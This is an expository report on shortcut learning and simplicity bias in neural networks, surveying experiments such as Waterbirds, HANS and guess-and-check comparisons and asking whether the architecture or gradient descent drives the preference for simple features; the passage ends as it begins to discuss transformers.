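# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias in neural networks: what counts as a shortcut and how to train against it

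## What are shortcut learning and simplicity bias?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model fits its training data with a pattern that stops working once conditions change. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions when more complex ones fit just as well. Researchers often treat the two together because many of the patterns that fail are simple, such as a background colour or a single word.

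*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) provides a much-used example, in which a neural network was trained to sort pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. The researchers had placed the birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. The network correctly classified every training picture and 97.3% of new ones. But its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%, when random guessing would get 50%. The network had probably relied on the background, and the average hid this because pictures with mismatched backgrounds were rare.

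### The basic terms

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. Training starts from examples, each of which pairs an input x (a picture) with a label y ("waterbird"). A loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a number that is small when the prediction is good. For classification the usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Standard training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

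minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A penalty, or regulariser, is an extra term that grows with some unwanted property of the model. Training then minimises

average loss + λ · R(θ)

where R measures the unwanted property and the number λ sets how much it weighs against fitting the data. A common example is the ℓ2 penalty, for which R(θ) is the sum of the squared parameters, so that training favours small ones.

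A network trained to classify birds can lower its average loss by using either the shape of the beak or the water in the background. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard training will tend towards the background if it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn.

The beak is a core feature, meaning its relation to the label should hold wherever people use the model. The water is a spurious feature, meaning it is correlated with the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on a spurious feature has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails under the conditions of intended use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information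 about the label beyond what the core part provides in training, but not in deployment. This is stricter than everyday usage, which counts the water as spurious even if the bird's shape alone determines the label. Definitions vary, but all of them depend on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to recognise habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

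This report often divides data into environments or groups. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. The strength of a spurious correlation can differ between environments. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The 60.0% above is the network's worst-group accuracy.

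An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples in which some correlation has changed, for instance pictures where half the waterbirds stand on land. Worst-group accuracy is a useful guide to out-of-distribution performance because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst of them if only the mix of groups changes.

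### Shortcuts as decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A decision rule here is the mapping from inputs to labels that a trained model carries out, and they classify rules by which tests they pass.

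Their toy problem is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" whenever there is a white pixel fails even on the training set, since moons contain white pixels too. An overfitted rule gets the training pictures right but fails the in-distribution test, which uses new pictures of the same kind. At least three rules pass both: go by the object's shape, go by its location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Moving the objects breaks the location rule, and resizing them breaks the counting rule. Only the shape rule still works after both changes, and it is the one most people would have intended.

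Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on these pictures. It learned to classify them by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. They add that a convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. The training pictures are equally consistent with location and with shape, so studying them could not reveal which rule the experimenters intended.

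The same thing happens to animals. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned to find their way through a maze apparently by small differences in the colour of the walls, which was odd, because rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability vanished. (The story reached them as a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

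Their machine example has firmer support. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital system alone gave 0.861.

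Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from the two systems. That does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, but a second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers resampled the data to control how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the pneumonia network did about as well at the third hospital system as at the first two. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the first two rose, but the gain did not carry over to the third. The researchers could not fully determine what else about the hospitals mattered, but a network that had learned only the signs of disease should not have behaved like this.

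Newer systems still fail in this way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on a camera image and a verbal instruction. If each instruction tends to appear with a particular visual cue in training, the robot's controller may follow the cue and ignore the instruction. The test is to give the robot instruction A in a scene with the cue for instruction B and count how often it attempts B.

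### A property of the learner and a property of the rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, describe simplicity bias as the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. The main such procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each computed from a few examples. Shah and colleagues also complain that the meaning of "simple" had remained vague. One of their examples is a classifier that tells white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is very simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complex but could be almost perfect. A learner with a strong simplicity bias will use the colour rule.

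Such a preference is called inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The network's design contributes to it, as the stars and moons show, and so do the loss function and the training procedure.

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the task people wanted the model to do, so you can't tell by inspecting the rule alone. A rule that identifies bears by their brown colour is a shortcut if the model also has to recognise polar bears, but it would work fine in a zoo that keeps only brown bears.

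Simple rules can be correct. For example, you can tell whether a whole number in decimal notation is even by looking only at its last digit. This rule ignores the rest of the input, but it works for every whole number.

Complex rules can also be shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) builds a test case from pictures of handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether the digit is smaller or greater than five. The last column of pixels contains a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns, and the bank differs between environments. The watermarks can predict the label very well, but a network must memorise the patterns one by one to use them, and enlarging the bank gives it more to memorise. A network that relies on the watermarks fails in a new environment, where the patterns are different. Recognising the digit is a simpler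 rule than memorising the watermarks, and it is the correct one. The same pictures also contain a simple shortcut, because the colour of the digit is correlated with the label. A preference for simple functions therefore pushes a network away from the watermark shortcut but towards the colour shortcut.

The literature does not always distinguish shortcut learning from simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of training procedures, defines spurious features as "simpler" features that may predict the label in training but do not generalise. Its own experiments, which add a label-revealing pixel to images of digits, fit this definition badly. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the more dominant feature and SGD's simplicity bias helps. The bias begins to hurt only when the pixel gets brighter.

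### Shortcuts in language data

Natural language inference provides some of the clearest evidence that ordinary datasets contain shortcuts and that models use them. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label depends on how the sentences relate, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

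Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, checked this by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions, where always giving the most common answer scores 34%. On the more varied MultiNLI, it scored about 53%. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, used their own hypothesis-only classifier and got 54% on MultiNLI, where guessing scores 33%.

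The clues come from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." As a result, "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" signal contradiction, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists those four words as the top clues for that label. Entailed sentences tend to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors".

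Replacing the crowd workers with language models makes the shortcuts stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers trained on the resulting hypotheses alone were right 86 to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written data. GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by saying that the people in it were swimming, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

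A hypothesis-only classifier shows that the clues exist, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into examples their classifier got right and examples it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests that the model relies on the clues, though sentences without a giveaway word may also be harder for other reasons.

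McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a sharper test based on word overlap. A model that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise will correctly conclude from "The judge was paid by the actor" that the actor paid the judge. It will wrongly draw the same conclusion from "The actor was paid by the judge". Their test set, HANS, contains thousands of pairs of the second sort. They trained four models on MultiNLI, and all four did well on its standard test. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, with chance at 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four on the overlap pairs, got 0% when the test simply swapped subject and object. Models that were guessing would have scored near chance, so scores this far below it suggest that the models were consistently applying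 a rule.

MultiNLI gave the models little training signal against the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could keep the overlap rule and handle these exceptions with a second shortcut based on negation.

### What a penalty would have to measure

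One response is to clean the data, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create new shortcuts. If you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Another response is to leave the data unchanged and add a term to the training loss that penalizes the model for relying on a shortcut.

A standard ℓ2 penalty does not prevent shortcut learning, because it penalises large parameters rather than reliance on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty's weight λ on their bird classifier from 0.0001 to 1. Under standard training, average accuracy stayed high, at 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The penalised network could no longer fit every training picture, and giving up the rare ones raised the training loss least.

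A penalty aimed at shortcuts needs an R(θ) that grows when the model relies on one, so somebody must define a shortcut in terms a computer can evaluate during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for R, but Clark and colleagues, who expect most shortcuts to be simple, concede that "it is not obvious how to penalize the use of simplistic patterns". Even a perfect measure of simplicity would penalize a legitimate simple rule, such as checking the last digit of a number, and miss a complex shortcut, such as memorising watermarks. The training data cannot show which rule is the shortcut either, since in the pictures of stars and moons the intended rule and the shortcut always give the same answer.

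## Why do neural networks prefer simple features?

In the waterbird pictures, the background predicts the label less reliably than the bird does, covers more pixels, and is probably easier to recognise. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers build datasets in which they control how complex each feature is and how well it predicts the label.

### Which features networks use when several would work

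Shah and colleagues call one feature simpler than another if the best classifier based on it needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. They generated inputs with 50 coordinates, each serving as a feature. In a "linear" coordinate, one class has positive values and the other negative ones, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. In one dataset, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab, and any one of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly.

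Scrambling a coordinate, by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples, removes its information about the label and so shows whether a trained network relied on it. When the linear coordinate was scrambled, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Scrambling all the other coordinates changed none of the predictions and barely changed the scores behind them. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, even with as many as 249 complex features. Networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

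The same thing happened with images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, a zero with a car for one class and a one with a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues found that networks can prefer a simpler feature even when, unlike the digit, it is the less reliable of the two. They trained networks on data in which a linear coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy, while 7-slab coordinates allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did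 not fix this.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which of several visual cues a network would use if all were equally predictive. In their training pictures of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. The test pictures mixed the cues so that they no longer always agreed. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the correct answer and 33.3% when shape does.

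Colour scored near 100% for all three types of network tested, over ten random initialisations each. The ResNet (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was removed from the set of cues, size took its place. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age, though less strongly. This result is a reason to worry about such preferences outside the laboratory.

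Scimeca and colleagues then estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels defined by that cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order. This ranking may not determine the outcome for every dataset, because the size of the training set may also matter. Marty and colleagues predict that a network moves from simple features to complex ones as the training set grows, once the better predictions justify a more complex model, and networks did so in their experiments on semi-synthetic data.

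### Features that are easier to extract

Complexity is not the only thing that matters. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They start from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, each of which tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The network receives

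x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the α's set how strongly each feature shows up. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without adding any information about the label. Both features need only a straight boundary, so Shah and colleagues' measure would count them as equally simple.

The statistically best classifier for such data ignores the α's. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how much more a network relies on the shortcut, relative to the core feature, than the best classifier does. In one experiment, the core feature alone predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. The networks showed a clear shortcut bias, which increased with depth. Linear models had little, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to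 create the bias, whether the units were tanh or ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same result. It approximates training by a simpler method, kernel regression, and asks how the network's predictions respond when you rescale a feature. In a linear network, the two features have equal influence whatever their strengths. In a ReLU network, feature 1 has more influence than feature 2 when

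(a₁μ₁)² > (a₂μ₂)²

where a is the strength of a feature and μ grows with its predictivity. A strong but less reliable feature can therefore outweigh a weak but more reliable one. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use, so this is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

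Hermann and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on waterbird pictures in which the bird predicted the label with 99% accuracy. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match fell much further than the best classifier's would. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they shrank the background or removed its colour. Networks may therefore rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds fill so much of the picture, not only because water is simpler to recognise than a bird.

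### Gradient descent or the architecture?

These experiments establish the preference, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to gradient descent, the family of training procedures that includes SGD, and others to the architecture, meaning the network's layers, connections and nonlinear units.

Gradient descent may produce this preference partly through the order in which networks learn. You can write a function as a sum of waves, where low-frequency waves change slowly as the input changes and high-frequency waves change quickly. Networks tend to learn the low frequencies earlier in training, which is called spectral bias. A single threshold needs mostly low frequencies, while a 5-slab pattern needs higher ones because its label flips back and forth. If the low-frequency part already gives the right labels, little error remains to drive the learning of anything else,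 an effect related to gradient starvation.

Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After training with gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate were roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. The slab weights had hardly changed from their random starting values.

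The optimiser can also affect how strongly a network prefers simple features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. On the same data and with the same two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. But Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so Adam does not reliably prevent it. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but a ResNet trained on images with Adam learned them more slowly.

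One argument that the architecture causes this preference is that a network with random parameters usually computes a simple function, even before any training. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows this even for a perceptron, a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are 2¹²⁸ ways to label them. A random perceptron without a bias term is far more likely to give nearly all the combinations the same label than a labelling chosen uniformly at random would be. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) finds that deep random networks tend to compute functions that change little even when the input changes a lot, but also that not every simple function is likely.

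Scimeca and colleagues use this idea to explain why colour beat the other cues. They cite an approximate upper bound on the probability that random parameters produce a function f,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants with a above zero. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the bound by the same factor, so solutions based on colour should fill much more of parameter space than solutions based on orientation.

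One experiment started with networks that relied on a known cue, shifted their parameters by a random amount and trained them again. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while networks that used other cues gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. Colour was the most resistant to switching, followed by shape, size and orientation, but the complexity estimates put shape and size in the opposite order. More importantly, where a shifted network ends up depends on both the optimiser and the architecture, so this test cannot show which of them is responsible for the preference.

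*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that the architecture contributes to simplicity bias, because it compares architectures without training them. The researchers gave networks of many designs random parameters, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the function it computed by its frequencies, polynomial order and compressibility. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight magnitude. Networks with tanh or sine units computed much more complex functions as depth and weights grew. Width made no difference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also describes settings where the preference for simplicity disappears.

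Popular neural networks therefore have a built-in preference for simple functions, but not all neural networks do. Teney and colleagues also found that complexity before training correlates strongly with complexity after training by gradient descent, so the initial preference seems to survive. It may be possible to change this preference by choosing, or even learning, a different nonlinear unit.

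### Removing gradient descent from the comparison

The cleanest way to separate the architecture's effect from the optimiser's is to keep the architecture and replace gradient descent with a procedure that adds no bias of its own. "Guess and check" does this by drawing random parameters repeatedly until a network fits the training data. If these networks behave like ones trained with gradient descent, the architecture explains the behaviour, and any remaining difference comes from the optimiser.

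In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the training data. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test set came up. They then estimated how likely a random network that fits the training data would be to give each pattern. The frequencies and estimates matched well across several architectures and datasets, with only minor differences between optimisers. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the preference for simple features. However, their estimates rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

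Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, reached a similar conclusion with optimisers that do not use gradients, which matched the accuracy of SGD on small training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with that comparison, which had started SGD from unusually large weights. These made the gradients tiny once the network fitted the data, so learning practically stopped. For each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 training pictures of zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new pictures, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

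They also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training picture correctly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check, which suggests that the gain from width comes from the optimiser. Deeper networks tended to do worse under both, which suggests that the loss from depth comes from the architecture. The main weakness is the small training sets, which had at most a few dozen pictures because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples.

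Theoretical work avoids that limit but uses simpler models. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where the "network" is a product of matrices and the task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix, which has a simple structure, from a few measurements. The paper proves that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. In a very wide product of random matrices, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix.

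Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so guess and check works well when the hidden matrix also has rank one. Gradient descent worked well at every width and depth tested in the experiments with linear and tanh units. The result for depth relies on strong assumptions, including linear units, and it conflicts with what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks.

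Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for guess and check in ReLU networks. If a small network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the small network can be placed inside the large one, with the incoming weights and biases of the spare units set so that they output zero. Their outgoing weights can then take almost any value without changing the answer. Each small solution therefore corresponds to a huge volume of large ones, which outweighs the volume of networks that fit the data but predict badly. The bound grows with W and is informative only when the examples outnumber the large network's hidden units, so it does not conflict with the result on width by Alexander and colleagues.

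Neither architecture nor gradient descent alone seems to explain the preference for simple features. Common architectures favour simple functions before training, and gradient descent can add a strong preference of its own, whose size depends on the network's width and starting weights. But Mingard and colleagues and Peleg and Hein used in-distribution tests, which do not show which of two predictive features a network uses. A more direct test would be to run guess and check on a small version of Shah and colleagues' data and then scramble the linear coordinate. If the randomly drawn networks' accuracy also fell to chance, the architecture alone would be enough to explain the shortcut.

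## When does a preference for simplicity help, and when does it hurt?

Every learning method needs an inductive bias, because training examples don't determine the labels of new inputs. For example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort ten new pictures into waterbirds and landbirds, and all of them are compatible with the training set. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs with two classes. A preference for simple functions can therefore help only if the labellings people care about are unusually simple.

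### The argument from compression

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real labellings have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than one in 500,000 random strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over labellings that look like coin flips, which no method could learn.

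No program can compute K exactly, but any way of compressing the labels gives an upper limit on it, and a trained classifier p provides one. You first describe the classifier and then use its predicted probabilities to encode each label. A label to which the classifier gave probability ½ costs one bit, and a label it predicted with near certainty costs almost nothing. Leaving out some small terms, the total is

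K(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Goldblum and colleagues computed such totals for networks trained on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) and on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases the total was far smaller than the length of a plain list of the labels, so those labels are far from random. The researchers also proved that if the labels are random and the training set is large, no classifier of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

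A short description also limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose a model h takes K(h) bits to describe in a suitable code, and there are n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points for a model of 1,000 bits and 26 points for one of 10,000 bits. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can still have a small gap if it compresses well after training.

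Goldblum and colleagues turned tabular data, on topics such as airline delays, into small images in which each pixel held the value of one column. They then trained a convolutional network on these images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the neighbouring pixels in these images were not. The network still did well, and the error limit from the formula was close to its actual test error. A general preference for simple functions is therefore enough to explain most of its success.

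Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3 assigned a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it got longer. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. Even GPT-2 with random parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones, so the preference can't come only from the training text.

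*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of such explanations, argues that they lack a proof connecting an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation. The formula above only partly answers this objection, because it remains valid if you replace K(h) with the code length from any other code fixed before seeing the data, including one that gives short codes to irregular functions. The case for simplicity therefore rests on the empirical finding that models with short descriptions fit real labels well.

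The formula also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on out-of-distribution data as a separate question. A rule that sorts birds by background could satisfy the formula and still fail on waterbirds over land. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, since a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial answer that generalises.

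### Weakening the preference on purpose

Networks prefer simple functions and real data are simple, but to show that this preference explains why networks generalise, you need to vary its strength and see how generalisation changes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports such an experiment with tanh networks, whose preference, unlike that of ReLU networks, weakens as the spread of the random starting weights grows.

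The researchers trained ten-layer networks on functions of seven binary inputs, using 64 of the 128 input combinations for training and the other 64 for testing. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method shrinks its list of 128 labels. 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of them at random gives chance accuracy on the test half. Networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors on simple target functions than networks with a standard deviation of 8. This advantage shrank as the target functions became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex ones.

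Even the weaker preference was very large. With the wide starting weights, a random network was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one. But this did not offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely in total. The researchers measured something close to this for the narrow starting weights. If the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), each extra 20 bits of complexity would make a level 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely, and nearly all random networks would compute complex functions.

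Changing the starting weights also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so the networks with wide starting weights might have done worse because they were harder to train. The researchers answer this objection well by predicting the outcome without training any network. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, this is about 1 in 850. The researchers multiplied such probabilities by how often random networks reach each level of complexity. For both kinds of starting weights, this predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

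In tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, more widely spread starting weights also led to more errors on new images. On MNIST, the difference shrank when the researchers made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels. These experiments show that too weak a preference for simplicity hurts. They don't show whether the usual preference is too strong, because the researchers could not make it much stronger than it already is in ordinary networks.

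### Tasks that call for more complex functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the usual preference for simplicity is too strong. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, they learned a new activation function, the nonlinear unit in a network, for each dataset. They described the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the network's loss on held-out data, and the process started again with new random weights. Finally, they froze the learned function and used it to train a network from scratch in the ordinary way.

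On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions did about as well as ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a popular smoothed version of ReLU. The usual preference for simplicity therefore seems close to ideal for these tasks, at least in the small, fully connected networks the study used.

The result changed when Teney and colleagues used the same images for regression, where the network outputs the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten options. On photographs of house numbers, one set of ReLU networks got 42.9% right after rounding to the nearest class, compared with 54.1% for networks with a learned activation function. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16.1% and 22.6%. The more accurate regression models also computed more complex functions, meaning that their output went up and down more along a straight line between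 two training examples. In classification, accuracy was not linked to complexity in this way.

A preference for simplicity had mixed results on tabular data. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly, and decision trees handle this more easily than ReLU networks. Across 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. But on some datasets, low complexity worked best and ReLU networks did quite well.

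Goldblum and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on tables, showed that a preference for simplicity does much better than having no useful preference. Teney and colleagues compared it with preferences fitted to each dataset. The two results are compatible because a preference can be good across many tasks and still be far from the best for a given one.

Whether a preference for simplicity helps can depend on what counts as simple. One arithmetic task was addition modulo 27, where the count returns to 0 after 26. A one-line program can do this, so the task has low Kolmogorov complexity. But the answers form a repeating pattern with sharp jumps, which ReLU networks learn slowly. They often fit the training examples long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. The learned activation functions looked like sine waves, and networks that used them learned the task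 about ten times as fast. With a single activation function trained on 22 such tasks together, average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 19.9% with ReLU.

### Steering a network away from the simple feature

Learned activation functions can also change which feature a network relies on. Teney and colleagues tested this on collages that, like those of Shah and colleagues, put an MNIST digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph, but they used ten classes instead of two. Again, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative.

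The researchers then learned one activation function for each part of the collage, using held-out collages in which only that part predicted the label. With the function learned for photographs, networks trained on the original ambiguous collages made more use of the photograph, but they remained less accurate on photographs than a network trained on data where only the photograph predicted the label. With enough training steps, the networks also drifted back to relying mainly on the digit, so training had to be stopped early to keep the benefit.

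The experiment confirms that the architecture influences which features a network uses, but the method needs held-out data in which the digit is uninformative, so someone must already know that the digit is the shortcut. The drift back to the digit suggests that gradient descent also influences which features the network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* supports this with an experiment in which only the optimiser changed. The data contained a simple spurious feature and a more complex core feature that was fully reliable. Networks trained with plain SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and did better on test data.

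### Transformers and larger image models

The networks in these experiments were small, and most used an older design. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The researchers trained replacements for two nonlinear parts, the GeLU units and the softmax function that determines how strongly each word or symbol draws on the others.

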